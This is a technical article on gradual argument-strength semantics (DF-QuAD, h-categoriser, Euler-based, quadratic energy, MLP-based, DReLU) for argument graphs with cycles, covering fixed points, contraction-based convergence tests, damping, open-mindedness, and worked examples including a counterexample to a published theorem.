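# Graded argument strength on cyclic graphs: convergence, oscillation and multiple fixed points

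## How graded strengths are computed, and what a cycle changes

Formal argumentation is a field of artificial intelligence that represents a debate as an argument graph, a directed graph whose nodes are arguments and whose edges are attacks or supports. The field took its present shape in 1995, when the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed judging arguments purely by their position in such a graph. Dung's graphs contain only attacks, and his method picks out sets of arguments that a reasoner can accept together. A gradual semantics is a finer-grained rule that takes each argument's attackers and supporters into account and assigns it a strength from 0 (fully rejected) to 1 (fully accepted). If the graph has no cycles, each argument's strength can be calculated once the strengths of its attackers and supporters are known. If the graph has a cycle, some argument's strength depends on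 itself, and the rule may yield one answer, no answer, or an answer that depends on the starting values.

Each argument starts with a base score, also called its initial weight or basic strength, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. The theory leaves the origin of these scores largely open. *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2018) mentions the certainty of an argument's premises and the trustworthiness of its source. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (Potyka, 2018) adds likes and retweets. *Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2016) describes a prototype that drew the scores from web searches.

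### One pass through a graph without cycles

Most gradual semantics work in two stages. An aggregation function combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number, positive if support prevails and negative if attack does. An influence function then raises or lowers the base score according to that number. Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018) showed in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* that the semantics they found in the literature all split into these two stages. They also require that an aggregate of zero leave the base score unchanged, so an argument with no incoming edges keeps its base score.

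A small debate about AI and jobs, which Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, use as their opening example, shows the two stages at work. It has four arguments, relabelled here:

- U: AI's effect on employment remains uncertain, since automation may replace some tasks and create new roles. Base score 0.5.
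- L: automation will inevitably cause massive job losses. Base score 0.9. L attacks U.
- H: earlier technological shifts sometimes led to new forms of work. Base score 0.1. H supports U.
- D: some long-term studies suggest that technology can complement human labour, modestly and slowly. Base score 0.2. D supports U.

Under the DF-QuAD semantics, L, H and D keep their base scores because they have no incoming edges. U has an in-degree (number of attackers and supporters) of 3. DF-QuAD subtracts each attacker's strength from 1 and multiplies the results, which here gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Doing the same for the supporters gives (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The aggregate is the attack product minus the support product, 0.1 − 0.72 = −0.62. It is negative because attack outweighs support, so the influence function moves U 62% of the way from its base score of 0.5 down to 0, which leaves 0.5 × 0.38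 = 0.19. Every argument now has its final strength, and the calculation visited each one once.

The same works on any acyclic graph. An argument without incoming edges starts at its final strength, and any other argument reaches its final strength one step after all its attackers and supporters have reached theirs. Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved this for every semantics that meets their basic conditions. If all arguments update at once, an argument's strength stops changing after as many steps as there are edges in the longest path leading to it. Potyka's technical report gives a more efficient method, which orders the arguments so that every edge points forward and then computes each one once, in that order. This takes time linear in the size of the graph, provided the two functions are quick to compute, whereas recomputing every argument at every step would take quadratic time.

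Without cycles, the starting values also don't affect the result. U could start at 0.99 and still finish at 0.19, because nothing that feeds into U depends on U.

### Five formulas

Five semantics recur in the literature on cycles. Write $\beta_i$ for the base score of argument $i$, $s_i$ for its strength, and $\mathrm{Att}(i)$ and $\mathrm{Sup}(i)$ for its attackers and supporters. Three of the five use the plain sum as their aggregate:

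$$\alpha_i=\sum_{j\in \mathrm{Sup}(i)} s_j-\sum_{j\in \mathrm{Att}(i)} s_j .$$

The weighted h-categoriser, which Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, introduced, handles attacks only:

$$s_i=\frac{\beta_i}{1+\sum_{j\in \mathrm{Att}(i)} s_j}.$$

Attackers add to the divisor, so they shrink an argument without ever reducing it to zero.

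DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", comes from Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*:

$$\pi_i=\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Att}(i)}(1-s_j)-\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Sup}(i)}(1-s_j),\qquad s_i=\begin{cases}\beta_i(1+\pi_i) & \pi_i\le 0\\ \beta_i+(1-\beta_i)\,\pi_i & \pi_i>0.\end{cases}$$

The strength moves towards 0 or 1, covering a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the size of the aggregate. An empty product counts as 1.

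The Euler-based semantics of Amgoud and Ben-Naim feeds the sum into an exponential:

$$s_i=1-\frac{1-\beta_i^2}{1+\beta_i e^{\alpha_i}}.$$

The rule is meant to prevent "big jumps", such as a single supporter raising an argument's strength from 0.1 to 0.9. No amount of attack can push a strength below $\beta_i^2$.

Potyka first described the quadratic energy model by differential equations. In steps it reads

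$$E_i=\frac{\alpha_i^2}{1+\alpha_i^2},\qquad s_i=\begin{cases}(1-E_i)\,\beta_i & \alpha_i\le 0\\ \beta_i+(1-\beta_i)E_i & \alpha_i>0.\end{cases}$$

Because of the square, a small aggregate hardly matters and a large one takes the strength most of the way to 0 or 1.

Last comes the MLP-based semantics, named after the multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, noticed that the two-stage rule closely resembles what an artificial neuron computes, and used the neuron's formula:

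$$s_i=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\beta_i}{\beta_i}\,e^{-\alpha_i}}.$$

The aggregate is added to the log-odds of the base score. Potyka's version also lets each edge have a weight, but here every support has weight 1 and every attack has weight −1.

The five can disagree a good deal, even on graphs this simple.

| Semantics | Strength of U in the jobs debate | Strength of an argument with base score 1 and one attacker of strength 1 |
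|---|---|---|
| Weighted h-categoriser | 0.26 (supporters left out) | 0.5 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.19 | 0 |
| Euler-based | 0.41 | 1 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| MLP-based | 0.35 | 1 |

Alfano and colleagues print 0.62 for the MLP-based strength of U in the jobs debate, but the formula in their paper gives 0.354. They use the debate as evidence that existing semantics can give opposite verdicts, but with the corrected value all the semantics they compare agree that the attack wins and differ only on the margin. The last column is better evidence for their complaint. An argument with a base score of exactly 1 keeps a strength of 1 under the Euler-based and MLP-based rules, whatever attacks or supports it, while under DF-QuAD a single attacker of full strength reduces it to 0.

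Amgoud and Ben-Naim proposed their rule for acyclic graphs only, and *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* (2022) leaves DF-QuAD out of its study because DF-QuAD was meant for such graphs. Both formulas can still be applied to cycles, and much of the later research does this.

### Closing a loop

Now let U answer back. L holds that the job losses are inevitable, which is just what U denies, so an attack from U on L is a natural addition. The graph now has a cycle of two edges, and the one-pass method has nowhere to begin: U has to wait for L, and L has to wait for U. What DF-QuAD supplies is a pair of equations:

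$$s_U=0.64-0.5\,s_L,\qquad s_L=0.9\,(1-s_U).$$

H and D still have strengths of 0.1 and 0.2, which account for part of the constant 0.64. Substituting the equation for L into the one for U gives $s_U=0.19+0.45\,s_U$, with the unknown on both sides. The solution is $s_U\approx 0.345$ and $s_L\approx 0.589$. U's attack on L lowers L's strength from 0.9, which in turn raises U's from 0.19.

The factor 0.45 is the gain of the cycle. If U rises by a small amount, L falls by 0.9 times that amount, and U then rises again by half of L's fall, which is 0.45 times the original rise. *Graduality in Argumentation* (2011) also goes once round the loop to get a single equation. In an isolated cycle of $n$ attacks with $n$ even, each argument's value is a solution of the equation obtained by applying the one-step rule $n$ times. When $n$ is odd, all the arguments share one value, and applying the rule once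 is enough.

DF-QuAD happens to give linear equations here. Under the MLP-based semantics the same graph leads to

$$s_U=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_L-0.3}},\qquad s_L=\frac{1}{1+\tfrac19 e^{\,s_U}},$$

which has no tidy solution by algebra. Numerically it comes out at about 0.363 for U and 0.862 for L.

For a graph of $n$ arguments, collect all the strengths into one list $s$ and write $F$ for the update map, the function that takes all current strengths and returns all the new ones. The equations then say

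$$s=F(s),$$

and a list of strengths that satisfies this, one that the update map leaves unchanged, is a fixed point. Gabbay and Rodrigues (2014), in *Equilibrium States in Numerical Argumentation Networks*, take this view from the outset and treat an argument graph as a generator of equations.

Checking a proposed fixed point is much easier than finding one, because each argument's equation involves only its own base score and its direct attackers and supporters. *Inferring Attack Relations for Gradual Semantics* (2022) uses this for the weighted h-categoriser, rearranging the equation to show that the strengths of an argument's attackers must add up to $(\beta_i-s_i)/s_i$. For example, an argument with base score 0.5 and strength 0.25 needs attackers with a total strength of exactly 1, whether or not it is on a cycle.

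A cycle affects only the arguments on it and those reachable from it. Arguments upstream of the cycle, such as H and D, still settle in one pass.

Cycles arise in ordinary situations. In Potyka's example, an investor is deciding whether to buy or sell a company's shares, and the two decisions are arguments that attack each other. An AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a judge, starts with the same kind of cycle because the two answers contradict each other. More cycles form when a debater attacks a rebuttal and the rebuttal's author attacks that reply in return.

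### Existence, uniqueness and arrival

In an acyclic graph, exactly one set of strengths satisfies the equations, and the calculation always finds it. With a cycle, there may be no fixed point, one, or many, and repeated updating may not reach one even if it exists.

A fixed point is easy to guarantee if the update map is continuous. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, stated in this form in the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022), says that any continuous map from a convex and compact set to itself has at least one fixed point. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, and compact, for sets of this kind, means closed and bounded. The set of all possible strength lists, $[0,1]^n$, is both. *Encoding argumentation frameworks with set attackers to propositional logic systems* (2025) checks the theorem's conditions one by one for equations between arguments, and *The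 Equational Approach to CF2 Semantics* (2012) reaches the same conclusion for any system of continuous equations that an attack graph generates.

The theorem is easy to see with one argument. Suppose an argument with base score 1 attacks itself under the h-categoriser, so that $s=1/(1+s)$. The right-hand side is greater than $s$ at $s=0$, where it equals 1, and less than $s$ at $s=1$, where it equals one half. Because it is continuous, it must equal $s$ somewhere in between, in this case at about 0.618. The same conclusion holds in higher dimensions, though the proof is hard.

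All five formulas qualify because they are continuous and their outputs stay between 0 and 1. The two branches of DF-QuAD and of quadratic energy meet at the base score when the aggregate is zero, and Potyka defines the MLP-based rule at base scores of 0 and 1 by taking limits. So each formula has at least one fixed point on every argument graph it covers, however many cycles the graph has.

Both conditions are needed to guarantee a fixed point. Without continuity, a rule could give an argument strength 1 if its attacker's strength is below one half and 0 otherwise. A self-attacking argument has no fixed point under this rule, since 1 leads to 0 and 0 leads to 1. Without boundedness, a fixed point may not exist or may not be unique. Mossakowski and Neuhaus study a linear semantics, direct aggregation, whose strengths range over all real numbers, and they point out that its equations may have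 no solution or several. In the simplest case, with no damping, an argument that supports itself must satisfy $s=\beta+s$, which has no solution if $\beta$ is nonzero and holds for every $s$ if $\beta$ is zero.

Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee a unique fixed point. Gabbay and Rodrigues consider two arguments that attack each other, where the strength of each is one minus the strength of the other. Any pair of strengths that adds up to 1 solves these equations. DF-QuAD gives the same equations when both base scores are 1. By contrast, the weighted h-categoriser has exactly one fixed point on every attack graph, cyclic or not. *Analytical Solutions for the Inverse Problem within Gradual Semantics* (2022) credits Pu with the first proof, for base scores of 1, and Amgoud and colleagues with extending it to other base scores. The paper then extends the result to a larger family of rules that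 also divide the base score by one plus some measure of attack.

That leaves the matter of getting there. Gabbay and Rodrigues distinguish between finding any solution at all, which is a job for standard numerical methods, and finding one that respects the values the arguments started with. Gradual semantics usually deal with both by fixing a procedure, simultaneous updating. Start from the base scores, apply the update map to all arguments at once, and repeat:

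$$s^{(0)}=\beta,\qquad s^{(k+1)}=F\big(s^{(k)}\big).$$

The final strengths are the limit of this sequence. In the jobs debate with the extra attack, DF-QuAD gives U the successive strengths 0.5, 0.19, 0.415, 0.276, 0.377, 0.314 and so on. These values alternate above and below 0.345, but they converge to it because their distance from it is multiplied by 0.45 every two steps.

Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that if the sequence has a limit, the limit is a fixed point. As $k$ grows, $s^{(k+1)}$ approaches the limit and, by continuity, $F(s^{(k)})$ approaches $F$ of the limit. Since $s^{(k+1)} = F(s^{(k)})$, the limit equals its own update. However, the sequence may not converge even when fixed points exist. For the two mutual attackers with base scores of 1, DF-QuAD has infinitely many fixed points, but it sends both strengths to 0, then both back to 1, and so on for ever. Such oscillation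 cannot occur if the update map is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor below 1.

If the limit does not exist, the usual definition gives no strengths. Mossakowski and Neuhaus treat a semantics as a partial function, which has values for only some graphs, and Potyka's technical report does the same. Potyka's neural-network paper instead marks strengths as undefined one argument at a time, so an argument upstream of an oscillating loop keeps its strength.

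Defining the final strengths as the fixed point works only if there is exactly one. Mossakowski and Neuhaus prefer the limit of the updating procedure because it gives at most one answer and, where there is an answer, a way to compute it. This choice means that the base scores are used twice, in the equations and as the starting point for the updating. With a contraction, the starting point makes no difference, since every starting point leads to the same fixed point. If there are several fixed points, the starting point can determine which of them gives the final strengths.

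## When updating is guaranteed to settle, and the price

The usual way to prove that simultaneous updating settles is to show that the update map $F$ is a contraction. This means that, for some fixed $\lambda<1$, applying $F$ to any two lists of strengths multiplies the distance between them by at most $\lambda$, where distance is the largest difference in any single argument's strength. Each step of the updating is then at most $\lambda$ times as long as the one before, so the steps add up to a finite distance and the strengths converge to a limit. There can be only one fixed point, because an update would leave the distance between two fixed points unchanged, and a contraction must shrink it. This result is called the contraction principle, or Banach's fixed-point theorem.

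### A test built from slopes

In *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation*, Potyka (2019) turned the principle into a test that can be applied to one argument at a time. The test depends on a function's maximum slope, called its Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input.

Take the aggregation function first. If no attacker or supporter changes by more than $d$, their sum changes by at most $d$ times the in-degree, so the slope of the sum is the in-degree. The same limit holds for DF-QuAD's products. A small rise in one attacker's strength changes the attack product by that amount times the remaining factors $1-s_j$, none of which exceeds 1. The influence function then multiplies the change by its own slope. An argument's new strength therefore changes by at most $d$ times the product of the two slopes, and the whole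 update map by at most $d$ times the largest such product in the graph:

$$\lambda=\max_i\;(\text{aggregation slope of } i)\times(\text{influence slope of } i).$$

If $\lambda<1$, the update map is a contraction, so updating settles. Mossakowski and Neuhaus had already proved convergence for sums and for influence functions with a bounded derivative, and Potyka's condition covers their results as special cases.

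The condition also limits how many steps are needed. Each argument's base score is within 1 of its fixed-point value, so after $k$ steps the error is at most $\lambda^k$. Getting the error below $\varepsilon$ therefore takes at most about $\ln\varepsilon/\ln\lambda$ steps, regardless of the number of arguments. For an error of 0.001, that is 66 steps when $\lambda=0.9$ and 10 when $\lambda=0.5$.

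### In-degree limits

For the semantics that use sums or products, updating is guaranteed to settle if every argument's in-degree is below 1 divided by the influence slope.

| Semantics | Largest influence slope | In-degree that always passes |
|---|---|---|
| Euler-based | $(1-\beta^2)/4$ | up to 4 |
| MLP-based | $1/4$ | up to 3 |
| Quadratic energy | $0.65\times\max(\beta,1-\beta)$ | 1 |
| DF-QuAD | $\max(\beta,1-\beta)$ | 1, if base scores lie strictly between 0 and 1 |

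Two of these rows differ from what Potyka prints. For product aggregation with the Euler-based influence function, both Potyka's technical report and the conference version give the limit as $\kappa/4$, where $\kappa$ is a parameter the Euler-based function doesn't have. This looks like a misprint, since the slope of 1/4 in the same paper gives an in-degree below 4. For quadratic energy, Potyka bounds the slope by $2\max(\beta,1-\beta)$, which is too loose to guarantee convergence even at in-degree 1. Mossakowski and Neuhaus use the true maximum slope of about 0.65, which occurs when the aggregate has a magnitude of about 0.58.

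An in-degree of exactly 4 still guarantees convergence under the Euler-based semantics because the factor is then $1-\beta^2$, which is below 1 for any positive base score. An argument with base score 0 stays at 0 under this rule and affects nothing, so one can delete it. But the guarantee weakens as the factor approaches 1. If the smallest base score is 0.1, the factor is 0.99 and the bound on the number of steps rises to 688.

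Knowing the base scores can relax the in-degree limits. Quadratic energy is guaranteed to settle at in-degree 2 if every base score lies between about 0.24 and 0.76, and the Euler-based semantics is guaranteed to settle at in-degree 5 if every base score is at least 0.45. Knowing the base scores doesn't help DF-QuAD at in-degree 2, because $\max(\beta,1-\beta)$ is never below one half. DF-QuAD's condition also matters at in-degree 1, where two mutual attackers with base scores of 1 flip between 1 and 0 forever. Beyond the limits, updating may or may not settle. Graphs that mix attack and support can make DF-QuAD and quadratic energy oscillate at in-degree 2, and the Euler-based semantics at in-degree 6.

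Updating can still converge on a graph that fails the test, as it does in the jobs debate with U's attack on L added. There, U has in-degree 3 and a base score of 0.5, so DF-QuAD's factor is 1.5 and the graph fails. But the test counted the edges from H and D, whose strengths never change. Arguments upstream of a cycle settle on their own, so one can treat them as constants and count only the edges that come from the cycle. That leaves one edge into U and one into L, with factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and the graph passes. The bound is then 66 steps for an error of 0.001, though the updating needs only 15.

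### Counting only the strongest

In-degree matters because every attacker and supporter contributes to a sum or product. Mossakowski and Neuhaus avoid this with an aggregation function called top, which subtracts the strength of the strongest attacker from that of the strongest supporter and ignores the rest. If no strength changes by more than $d$, each of the two maxima changes by at most $d$ and their difference by at most $2d$, so the slope is at most 2 however many arguments attack or support.

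Any influence function with a slope below one half then gives a contraction on every graph. The Euler-based function qualifies because its slope is at most 1/4, and Mossakowski and Neuhaus call its combination with top the max Euler-based semantics. Each update at least halves the error, so ten updates bring it below 0.001 on any graph, regardless of size or cycles. They present this semantics and two others that use top as the first to converge on all graphs with both attacks and supports. They also prove that no semantics that uses the plain sum and meets their basic conditions converges on all such graphs.

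Whether only the strongest argument should count is a matter of taste. Amgoud and colleagues defended the idea with the example that most people would believe one Fields medallist who asserts something over three students who deny it. The idea is less attractive when the attackers are independent and about equally strong, because all but one of them then add nothing.

### Damping

The other way to lower the slope is to scale down the aggregate. Potyka adds a parameter $\kappa$, called conservativeness, that divides the aggregate before it enters the influence function. DF-QuAD then converges whenever the in-degree is below $\kappa$. With $\kappa=5$, quadratic energy is guaranteed to converge up to in-degree 7, by the sharper slope bound of 0.65. On a two-argument graph where both semantics oscillate, Potyka found that DF-QuAD settled once $\kappa$ was 1.9 and quadratic energy once it was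 2.1.

In the linear semantics of Mossakowski and Neuhaus, direct aggregation, the same idea gives an exact solution. Each strength is the base score plus the aggregate divided by a damping factor $\delta$. Let $G$ be the matrix with entry 1 where argument $j$ supports argument $i$, −1 where it attacks, and 0 elsewhere. The fixed-point equation and its solution are

$$s=\beta+\tfrac1\delta Gs,\qquad s=\left(I-\tfrac1\delta G\right)^{-1}\beta .$$

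If $\delta$ exceeds the largest in-degree, the inverse exists and repeated updating converges to this solution. Updating builds the solution as the series $\beta+G\beta/\delta+G^2\beta/\delta^2+\dots$, where the $k$-th power of $G$ captures the influence arriving along paths of $k$ edges. Each extra trip around a cycle lengthens the path, so its contribution shrinks.

In the jobs debate with the extra attack, the largest in-degree is 3, so $\delta=4$ is enough. Solving $s_U=0.5+(0.3-s_L)/4$ and $s_L=0.9-s_U/4$ gives about 0.373 for U and 0.807 for L.

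A variant of direct aggregation passes the strengths through an S-shaped function to keep them between −1 and 1, and it converges under the same condition. Mossakowski and Neuhaus regard this pair as the best compromise for those who want to use sums, provided that $\delta$ is larger than any in-degree that will occur. $\delta$ therefore has to be fixed in advance, because raising it whenever an argument gains too many attackers changes strengths throughout the graph, even in parts unconnected to the new attack.

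"Damping" can also mean taking a weighted average of the old strengths and the new ones at each update. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) does this when ranking the arguments in a debate, using a language model's scores for how strongly one argument in each pair attacks the other. Averaging changes the path the updates take but not the fixed points, whereas dividing the aggregate by $\kappa$ or $\delta$ changes the fixed points themselves.

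GRASP's practical settings can also lie far outside the range its proof covers. Misra and colleagues prove that their update is a contraction if the coefficient on attacks is at most 1 divided by four times the largest total attack on any argument, with a similar limit for defence. Because the proof covers the worst case, they treat both coefficients as tuning parameters and set the one for attacks to 1. The theorem would then apply only if the attacks on each argument added up to at most 0.25. In their debates with 40 arguments, where every argument may attack every other, that would be an average weight of about 0.006 per attack.

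*On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) applies the slope method to a more complicated setting, where sets of assumptions attack or support a single assumption. Combining the members of a set introduces another slope, which equals the size of the largest set if the combining rule uses a sum or product.

### What the guarantee costs

A low slope makes updating settle because it limits how much arguments can affect one another. It therefore also limits how far they can move from their base scores. Potyka gives the bound: if the aggregate always lies between $-B$ and $B$, and the influence function has slope $\lambda^\iota$, then

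$$\beta_i-B\lambda^\iota\;\le\; s_i\;\le\;\beta_i+B\lambda^\iota .$$

The bound holds because an aggregate of zero leaves the base score unchanged, and moving the aggregate from zero to at most $B$ can change the result by at most $B\lambda^\iota$.

For the max Euler-based semantics, $B=1$ and the slope is 1/4, so no argument can move more than 0.25 from its starting strength. The formula's actual limits are tighter: the largest possible rise is about 0.20 and the largest fall about 0.13. For example, an argument that starts at 0.8 cannot drop below 0.72, whatever attacks it.

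For all the semantics discussed so far, the factor $\lambda$ that guarantees convergence also limits how far strengths can end up from their base scores. If every strength is 0, no argument influences another, so the update map returns the base scores and $F(0)=\beta$. A fixed point $s$ satisfies $F(s)=s$, so its distance from $\beta$ is the distance from $F(s)$ to $F(0)$, which is at most $\lambda$ times the distance from $s$ to 0. For strengths between 0 and 1, this is at most $\lambda$. On a graph with a factor of 0.5, for example, no argument ends up more than 0.5 from its base score.

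Potyka calls the lost property open-mindedness, which is a semantics' ability to move a strength arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 given enough attackers or supporters. One example compares semantics on a single argument with 1, 10 or 100 attackers, where every base score is 0.9. The strengths below come from the formulas, and Potyka's printed values are about 0.001 higher. The table also adds rows for the MLP-based semantics and DF-QuAD.

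| Semantics | 1 attacker | 10 attackers | 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Euler-based | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Euler-based | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| Quadratic energy, $\kappa=5$ | 0.872 | 0.212 | 0.003 |
| MLP-based | 0.785 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.497 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The only semantics in the table that converges on every graph hardly responds to attack. The Euler-based semantics cannot go below $\beta^2=0.81$. Quadratic energy with $\kappa=5$ stays open-minded, since enough attackers can offset any divisor, but it needs five times as many. Damping limits DF-QuAD more because its aggregate never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so with $\kappa=1.9$ an argument always keeps at least 47% of its base score.

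The MLP-based semantics seems to offer the best trade-off here. It is guaranteed to converge up to in-degree 3, and it responds strongly to 10 attackers. Its weakness is that an argument with a base score of exactly 0 or 1 always keeps that score. The guarantee also doesn't cover an argument with 10 attackers, whose in-degree is far above the limit. This doesn't matter in the example, which has no cycles, but on a cyclic graph one may want both guaranteed convergence and a strong response for such an argument.

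### Balancing the two aims

Open-mindedness also has a drawback. Potyka and Booth (2024), in *Balancing open-mindedness and conservativeness in quantitative bipolar argumentation*, point out that when argument strengths are summed, enough very weak arguments can overturn anything. A thousand attackers of strength 0.01 add up to 10, and quadratic energy then leaves an argument with 1% of its base score. In a summary of film reviews, many remarks that the acting was okay should not add up to a verdict that it was great.

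Conservativeness in their paper is a property of a semantics, not the parameter $\kappa$. In its absolute form, attackers cannot push a strength below the smaller of the base score and 1 minus the strength of the strongest attacker, and supporters cannot push it above the larger of the base score and the strength of the strongest supporter. This is so restrictive that if all base scores are at most 0.5, their semantics of this kind can never lift any argument above 0.5. The relative form limits what fraction of the distance from its base score to 0 or 1 an argument's strength can move. In the simplest version, attackers no stronger than 0.01 can remove at most 1% of a base score, however many there are.

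DF-QuAD already has the relative property, but Potyka and Booth no longer count it as open-minded. Their definition requires that enough attackers can win even against existing supporters, and under DF-QuAD a single supporter of strength 1 keeps the aggregate from ever being negative. They therefore propose a new aggregate,

$$p\cdot\max_{j\in\mathrm{Sup}(i)} s_j-(1-p)\cdot\max_{j\in\mathrm{Att}(i)} s_j,$$

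where $p$ is the supporters' share of the total strength of all attackers and supporters. The strongest arguments set the range and the totals decide where in that range the aggregate falls. Combined with DF-QuAD's influence function, this gives the CRC semantics, which is both open-minded and relatively conservative.

The new aggregate doesn't guarantee convergence, though. Two mutual attackers with base scores of 1 still flip forever, because with one attacker and no supporters the new aggregate is the same as DF-QuAD's. Using maxima also doesn't remove the dependence on in-degree. If an argument has one supporter of strength 1 and a hundred attackers, raising each attacker's strength from 0 to 0.01 reduces the supporters' share from 1 to one half and the aggregate from 1 to 0.495.

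### The DReLU semantics

Alfano and colleagues start from a different complaint about sums. If an argument has two attackers and no supporters, all of strength 1, the sum is −2. With 102 attackers and 100 supporters it is still −2, although the two sides are now almost even. Their aggregate divides by the size of the dispute. Write $\alpha_i^+$ and $\alpha_i^-$ for the total strength of the supporters and of the attackers, and $\alpha_i$ for the difference. Then

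$$\delta_i=\frac{\alpha_i\,|\alpha_i|}{q(\alpha_i^+,\alpha_i^-)},\qquad s_i=\frac{\mathrm{DReLU}\big((2\beta_i-1)+\gamma\,\delta_i\big)+1}{2},$$

where $q$ is either the larger of the two totals or their sum, and $\delta_i$ is 0 if both totals are 0. DReLU, short for double rectified linear unit, leaves numbers between −1 and 1 alone and cuts off everything outside that range. The formula is simpler than it looks: the strength is $\beta_i+\gamma\delta_i/2$, cut off at 0 and 1. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much attackers and supporters matter relative to the base score.

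The semantics is open-minded and can oscillate, so Alfano and colleagues looked for conditions under which it settles, using a smoothed version that rounds off the two corners of DReLU. Their Theorem 2 states that updating converges if $\gamma<1/d$ when $q$ is the larger total, or $\gamma<2/(3d)$ when $q$ is the sum, where $d$ is the largest in-degree. Both conditions are Potyka's test, which requires the product of the influence slope, $\gamma/2$, and the aggregation slope, $2d$ or $3d$ respectively, to be below 1. The smoothing isn't necessary, because the test requires only a bound on the slope and the unsmoothed version has the same bound.

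The guarantee again limits how far arguments can move. Since $\delta_i$ is at most $d$ in size, an argument in a graph that satisfies the theorem's condition moves by less than 1/2, or less than 1/3 when $q$ is the sum. Any graph with an edge fails the condition at $\gamma=1$, the setting that Alfano and colleagues describe as giving equal weight to base scores and to other arguments. Even so, when they ran their semantics at $\gamma=1$ on 3,000 benchmark graphs with 100 to 3,000 arguments each, at least 95% converged.

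In Theorem 3, Alfano and colleagues make a much stronger claim, without proof, that the smoothed version converges for every positive $\gamma$ provided that each argument lies on at most one cycle. This is false as stated. A counterexample is two arguments that attack each other, both with a base score of 1, when $\gamma=3$, the top of the range in the paper's own sensitivity analysis. Each argument lies on exactly one cycle. With no supporters, $\delta_i$ is minus the attacker's strength, so the rule with corners is $1-1.5\,s_j$, cut off at 0 and 1. Both strengths fall from 1 to 0, because $1-1.5$ is negative, and then return to 1. With the paper's degree of smoothing, the smoothed version alternates between about 0 and 0.997.

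The pair still oscillates when the base scores are less extreme. With base scores of 0.9, it alternates between 0 and 0.9. The original pair has a fixed point at 0.4 for both arguments, but the updating jumps back and forth across it. For the rule with corners and base scores of 1, the oscillation begins at $\gamma=2$, where each edge passes on a change at full size.

A weaker version of the theorem holds when each argument lies on at most one cycle. Each argument then has at most one attacker or supporter on its own cycle, and its other attackers and supporters settle independently of it. Applying the slope test to one cycle at a time shows that updating converges for $\gamma<1$ when $q$ is the larger total and for $\gamma<2/3$ when $q$ is the sum, whatever the in-degree.

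## Graphs with attacks only: upper and lower bounds that close in

The slope test uses only the size of a change in strength, not its direction, which makes it stricter than necessary for the weighted h-categoriser. The slope of that rule is at most the base score, so the test requires in-degree times base score to be below 1. An argument with a base score of 1 therefore fails with even one attacker. Yet the h-categoriser converges on every attack graph. The proof uses order instead of slopes. If all edges are attacks, raising one strength can lower other strengths at the next step but cannot raise any.

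### Two sequences of bounds

We write $s\le t$ if no argument is stronger in the list $s$ than in the list $t$. With attacks only, the update map $F$ reverses this order for all five formulas, so $s\le t$ implies $F(s)\ge F(t)$. Applying $F$ twice therefore preserves the order.

Updating starts from the base scores, and attacks can only lower those, so every later list is at most $s^{(0)}=\beta$. In particular $s^{(1)}\le s^{(0)}$ and $s^{(2)}\le s^{(0)}$. Applying $F$ to the first of these gives $s^{(2)}\ge s^{(1)}$, and applying it to the second gives $s^{(3)}\ge s^{(1)}$. Continuing in this way produces

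$$s^{(1)}\le s^{(3)}\le s^{(5)}\le\dots\le s^{(4)}\le s^{(2)}\le s^{(0)}.$$

The even steps are decreasing upper bounds, and the odd steps are increasing lower bounds. Every fixed point $p$ lies between them. It is at most $\beta$, so $p=F(p)$ is at least $F(\beta)=s^{(1)}$, hence at most $s^{(2)}$, and so on. After one update, any other starting list of strengths is also at most $\beta$, so the same bounds apply from then on.

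Pu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Argument Ranking with Categoriser Function*, give an example with five arguments, all with a base score of 1. Argument 4 attacks argument 1. Arguments 2, 4 and 5 attack argument 2, so it attacks itself. Arguments 3 and 5 attack argument 4, and arguments 2 and 5 attack argument 5. Nothing attacks argument 3, which stays at 1. The h-categoriser gives the others these strengths:

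| Step | Kind of bound | Argument 1 | Argument 2 | Argument 4 | Argument 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | upper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | lower | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | upper | 0.750 | 0.522 | 0.429 | 0.632 |
| 3 | lower | 0.700 | 0.387 | 0.380 | 0.464 |
| 4 | upper | 0.725 | 0.448 | 0.406 | 0.540 |
| 5 | lower | 0.711 | 0.418 | 0.394 | 0.503 |
| Limit | | 0.715 | 0.427 | 0.398 | 0.515 |

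The bounds can determine how arguments rank before they determine the exact strengths. After step 5, argument 2 is certain to end up stronger than argument 4, because its lower bound (0.418) exceeds argument 4's upper bound (0.406).

A decreasing sequence bounded below by 0 has a limit, and so does an increasing sequence bounded above by 1. Call these limits $\bar s$ and $\underline s$, respectively. By continuity, $F(\bar s)=\underline s$ and $F(\underline s)=\bar s$. If the limits are equal, their common value is the only fixed point, and updating converges to it from every starting point. If they differ for some argument, that argument's strength alternates forever, approaching the two limits in turn.

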